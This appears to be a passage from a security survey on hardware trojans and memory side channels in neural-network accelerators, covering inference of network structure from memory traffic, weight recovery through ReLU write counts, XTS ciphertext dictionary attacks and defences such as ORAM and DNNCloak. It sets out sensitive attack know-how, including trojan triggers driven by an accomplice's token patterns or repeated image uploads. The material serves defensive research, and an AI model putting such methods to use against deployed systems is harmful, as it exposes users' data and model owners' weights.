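1. The circuit counts the writes in each window of, for example, 100 memory requests. An accelerator keeps a layer's results on the chip until the buffers fill up, so it does most of its writing near the end of the layer. A window with many writes therefore marks a layer boundary.
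2. The circuit compares the layer's reads with its writes. A high ratio indicates a fully connected layer, and a lower one indicates a convolutional layer.

The ratios differ because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many places in the image, while a fully connected layer uses it once per image. In AlexNet, for example, the third convolutional layer has about 885,000 weights, 43,000 inputs and 65,000 outputs. If the accelerator transfers each value once, it reads about 14 values for every one it writes. The first fully connected layer has 37.7 million weights and only 4,096 outputs, so the ratio is about 9,200.

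Image classifiers usually end with fully connected layers, so the trojan uses these layers to predict when a new image will arrive. The circuit for this takes up about 170 square micrometres, roughly a fifth of the whole trojan. It uses bit shifts and a comparison instead of division, which would need more area.

Encryption disables the fractal detector, but the first part of the trigger still works because it uses only the request types. It is also more useful to a trojan that targets weights, because a signal for the start of each image or layer can reset the read counter.

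The test would need changes for a language model, in which nearly all the weights are in matrices that behave like fully connected layers. But such a model rereads most of its weights for every token. If the layout stays fixed, the trojan could store the address of one weight block and restart its count whenever that address reappears.

### Working out the network's structure

Memory traffic can reveal much more than where a layer begins. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that someone who sees only memory requests and their timing can infer a network's structure even if the accelerator encrypts the data.

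Their method relies on the fact that each layer reads what the previous one wrote. When the accelerator starts reading addresses that it has just written, a new layer has begun. It never writes to the weights during inference, which distinguishes them from feature maps. The number of addresses then gives the amount of each kind of data. For a convolutional layer with square filters,

number of weights = *F*² × *D*_in × *D*_out

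number of outputs = *W*² × *D*_out,

where *F* is the width of a filter, *W* is the width of the output, and *D*_in and *D*_out are the numbers of input and output channels.

These equations can have several solutions. Three of the possibilities for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 384 input channels, produce exactly the same totals:

| Filter size | Output | Number of weights | Number of outputs |
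|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 6 × 6, 256 channels | 884,736 | 9,216 |
| 6 × 6 | 12 × 12, 64 channels | 884,736 | 9,216 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 × 4, 576 channels | 884,736 | 9,216 |

The first row shows the real layer. For all of AlexNet, Hua and colleagues found 24 possible structures, whose accuracy after training ranged from 46.5 to 58.8 percent. They found nine for SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, by assuming that its repeated modules were identical. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) aims to reduce such lists to a few candidates by exploiting how accelerators reuse data.

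Someone who wants to copy the product could train all 24 candidate structures and keep the best. A trojan's designer would need the correct structure, because otherwise they would assign the counts to the wrong weights. But a designer who targets a public model already knows its structure.

*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) points out that shuffling addresses doesn't hide the boundaries between layers, because a later layer still reads the same shuffled addresses that an earlier layer wrote.

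### When the requests depend on the data

*GuardNN*'s threat model treats the network's structure as public, so the design doesn't try to hide any of this. The paper claims only that the access pattern doesn't depend on the inputs or the weights. If that is true, an observer learns nothing secret from the pattern. But a pattern that never varies also helps a trojan that counts reads, because the attacker can know exactly when each weight will arrive. *GuardNN*'s argument therefore supports the secrecy claim but not premise 4.

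The claim also has exceptions. *GuardNN* names one itself, dynamic pruning, in which the accelerator skips some values during inference to save work. Many accelerators, for example, don't write the zeros that the ReLU activation function produces. Hua and colleagues showed that the number of writes then reveals information about the weights. Suppose that an attacker submits an image with a single nonzero pixel of value *x*. An output that depends on this pixel through a weight *w* and a bias *b* is

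max(0, *wx* + *b*).

The attacker varies a pixel's value *x* until the output switches between zero and nonzero, which changes the number of memory writes. At that point *wx* + *b* = 0, where *w* is the weight and *b* is the bias, so *w* = −*b*/*x*. If the switch happens at *x* = 0.5, the weight is −2 times the bias. The attacker can repeat this for other pixels to express all of a filter's weights as multiples of its bias.

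This gives a trojan's designer some of the information needed to write chosen values into a private model encrypted in counter mode. It also makes counting requests harder, because their number now varies with the input.

Software that computes activation functions on ordinary processors can leak in a similar way. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from networks running inside Intel's SGX and reports that popular machine learning frameworks widely use activation functions whose memory accesses depend on the input. Accelerators are less exposed because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they can compute ReLU in a dedicated circuit that always takes the same time.

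The first step in a language model reads memory addresses that depend on the input. It converts each token into a list of numbers by reading that token's row of an embedding table. Recommendation models do the same with users and products. *GuardNN* includes one such model, DLRM, in its benchmarks, so its claim that the access pattern is fixed seems too broad unless the accelerator handles these lookups in some other way.

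With a fixed layout, the same token always leads to the same addresses, even if the layout is secret. An observer could guess which rows belong to the most common tokens by how often each row is read. A trojan could also use the lookups as a trigger. An accomplice would send prompts in which two rare tokens alternate in a prearranged pattern, and the trojan would detect that pattern in the addresses without identifying the tokens. Other users' requests and on-chip caching could obscure the signal, so the accomplice might have to repeat it.

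Reading the entire table every time would remove the leak. In a model with 7 billion weights, a table that stores 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of 32,000 tokens takes up 262 megabytes. Reading all of it would add about 2 percent to the 14 gigabytes the accelerator reads per token. Recommendation models can have far larger tables, which would take too long to read in full.

This leak is harder to fix in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a small network called a router picks a few groups of weights, called experts, for the accelerator to read for each token. If a model has 32 layers and picks two of eight experts in each, there are 28 possible pairs per layer. The choices for one token could carry up to 154 bits, while 15 bits are enough to identify a token among 32,000. The real figure is lower because the choices in different layers are related, and processing many tokens together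 mixes their choices. Even so, the reads could reveal a good deal about a user's text.

Routing also makes a simple read count unreliable, since the same position in the count can belong to different experts. Reading all eight experts every time would hide the router's choices, but it would quadruple the traffic for these weights and restore the fixed order that a counting trojan relies on.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

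An observer who can see the encrypted data as well as the requests can learn more if the accelerator uses XTS, because writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. *CipherGuard* (2025) describes two attacks that exploit this. In a dictionary attack, the attacker records the ciphertext that each known value produces at one address, then looks up later ciphertexts in that list. In a collision attack, the attacker only checks whether the ciphertext has changed. For example, some cryptographic programs swap two values if a secret bit is 1 and write them back unchanged if it is 0. The program does the same work in both cases, but the ciphertext changes only if the bit is 1.

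Two attacks from 2025 showed that this is cheap to exploit on servers. WireTap used a passive interposer to read ciphertext from older Intel servers with DDR4 memory and build such a dictionary. Its researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then extended the method to DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. Their setup used second-hand equipment and cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

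The main target was the key that Intel servers use to sign reports about the software they run. The signing program fills a table with precomputed values and uses a few bits of the key at a time to choose an entry. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries, matched later ciphertexts to them, and recovered the key from a single signing operation. They could then sign false reports for Intel's SGX and TDX. They also passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check with a report from a different computer while running their workloads without protection.

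AMD's newest servers stop host software from reading encrypted memory, but they don't stop an interposer from doing so. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes extracting keys from these servers too, and reports AMD's statement that it plans no mitigation. AMD and Intel both treat the attack as out of scope, as they do Battering RAM.

A memory trojan could read the same ciphertext without an interposer, but it would lack many of the advantages these attackers had. They controlled the operating system and used it to place the target data on the one memory channel they could observe, force data out of the cache, and control the program's timing.

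Neural networks leak through the same channel. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses ciphertext to steal weights from networks in protected environments, and *Cipher Steal* (2025) recovers the networks' inputs without needing their structure or weights. During inference, the weights' ciphertext stays the same. Equal ciphertexts can be informative for the inputs and feature maps, which change constantly, often at the same addresses.

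A trojan could use repetition as a trigger. If an accomplice uploads the same image three times in a row and the software puts it at the same address, XTS produces the same ciphertext each time. The trojan only has to store a few bytes from one block of the first copy and compare them with the same bytes in the next two. This trigger wouldn't work with pictures from a camera or in counter mode.

Processor makers gave up changing the encryption with every write because, as *Obelix* (2025) explains, this doesn't scale to gigabytes of memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. Accelerators that generate version numbers on the chip can use counter mode, which removes the leak caused by reusing the same encryption across writes.

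### Path ORAM and its cost

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, hides which data a program uses by moving the data after every access. Path ORAM, a well-known version that Stefanov and colleagues published in 2013, arranges memory as a binary tree. Each node has room for several encrypted blocks, typically four, with dummy blocks in the unused places. The chip assigns every real block to a random leaf and keeps it somewhere on the path between the root and that leaf, or temporarily on the chip. An access works as follows:

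1. The chip looks up the block's leaf and reads every block on the path to it.
2. It takes out the block it wants and assigns it to a new random leaf.
3. It encrypts the blocks again and writes them back along the same path, moving real blocks as far towards the leaves as their assignments allow.

An observer sees the chip read and rewrite one random path, whichever block it wanted and whether it was reading or writing.

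ORAM's drawback is the extra memory traffic. A model with 7 billion bf16 weights has about 219 million blocks of 64 bytes, which need a tree with around 28 levels. Reading one block requires reading 112 blocks and writing 112, so each pass over the 14 gigabytes of weights moves about 3.1 terabytes. At 3 terabytes per second, a pass would take about a second instead of 5 milliseconds. That excludes the time to look up leaf positions, which take up too much space to store on the chip. Zhao and colleagues accept that ORAM would hide the reads and writes their trojan relies on, but call it impractical for accelerators because of the bandwidth it uses.

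ORAM also protects less against a trojan that counts accesses than its overhead suggests. If the accelerator still requests its weights in a fixed order, the thousandth access still fetches the thousandth block. The trojan can't tell which of the 112 blocks on the path is the target, but it could flip the same bit in all of them. In counter mode without tags, this would make the chosen change to the target, but also unwanted changes to any other real weights on the path. Hiding the target properly would still require a random order.

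### DNNCloak: hiding only the useful clues

Che and Wang propose DNNCloak, a lower-overhead scheme that hides only the information an observer needs to work out the network's structure. It splits convolutional layers into a random number of smaller ones, which creates extra layer boundaries. It keeps a random share of each feature map on the chip, so the number of addresses no longer reveals the layer's size. It also adds dummy accesses to pooling layers, which shrink feature maps. In the researchers' tests, pooling layers made about 32 accesses per millisecond, compared with 95 for convolutional layers. A small keyed circuit shuffles the addresses, using 6 bytes of on-chip storage and adding less than three clock cycles of delay.

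Che and Wang report that DNNCloak can cut memory time to 86 percent of an unprotected accelerator's. DNNCloak keeps part of the feature maps on the chip, which avoids some memory traffic. An unprotected accelerator with the same extra buffer might save as much time or more, so the figure doesn't show that the hiding itself adds no memory time.

DNNCloak would do little against a trojan that targets a public model. When it splits a layer, it keeps the filter's weights on the chip for all the parts, so each weight still crosses the bus once and presumably in the same order. It also protects the weights with a secret permutation instead of encrypting them all, which would let a trojan recognize any unencrypted targets by value, without counting transfers. Che and Wang justify this choice by citing a performance loss of more than 50 percent for full encryption, but *GuardNN*'s prototype lost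 far less.

The random padding in Yan and colleagues' ObfusBFA may be more useful here, although they designed it against Rowhammer. Each dummy neuron adds weights for the accelerator to read, which shifts the count for everything after it by an amount that changes each time the software loads the model. A trojan could correct part of the shift by restarting its count at each layer boundary, but it would still have to account for the dummies inside the layer.
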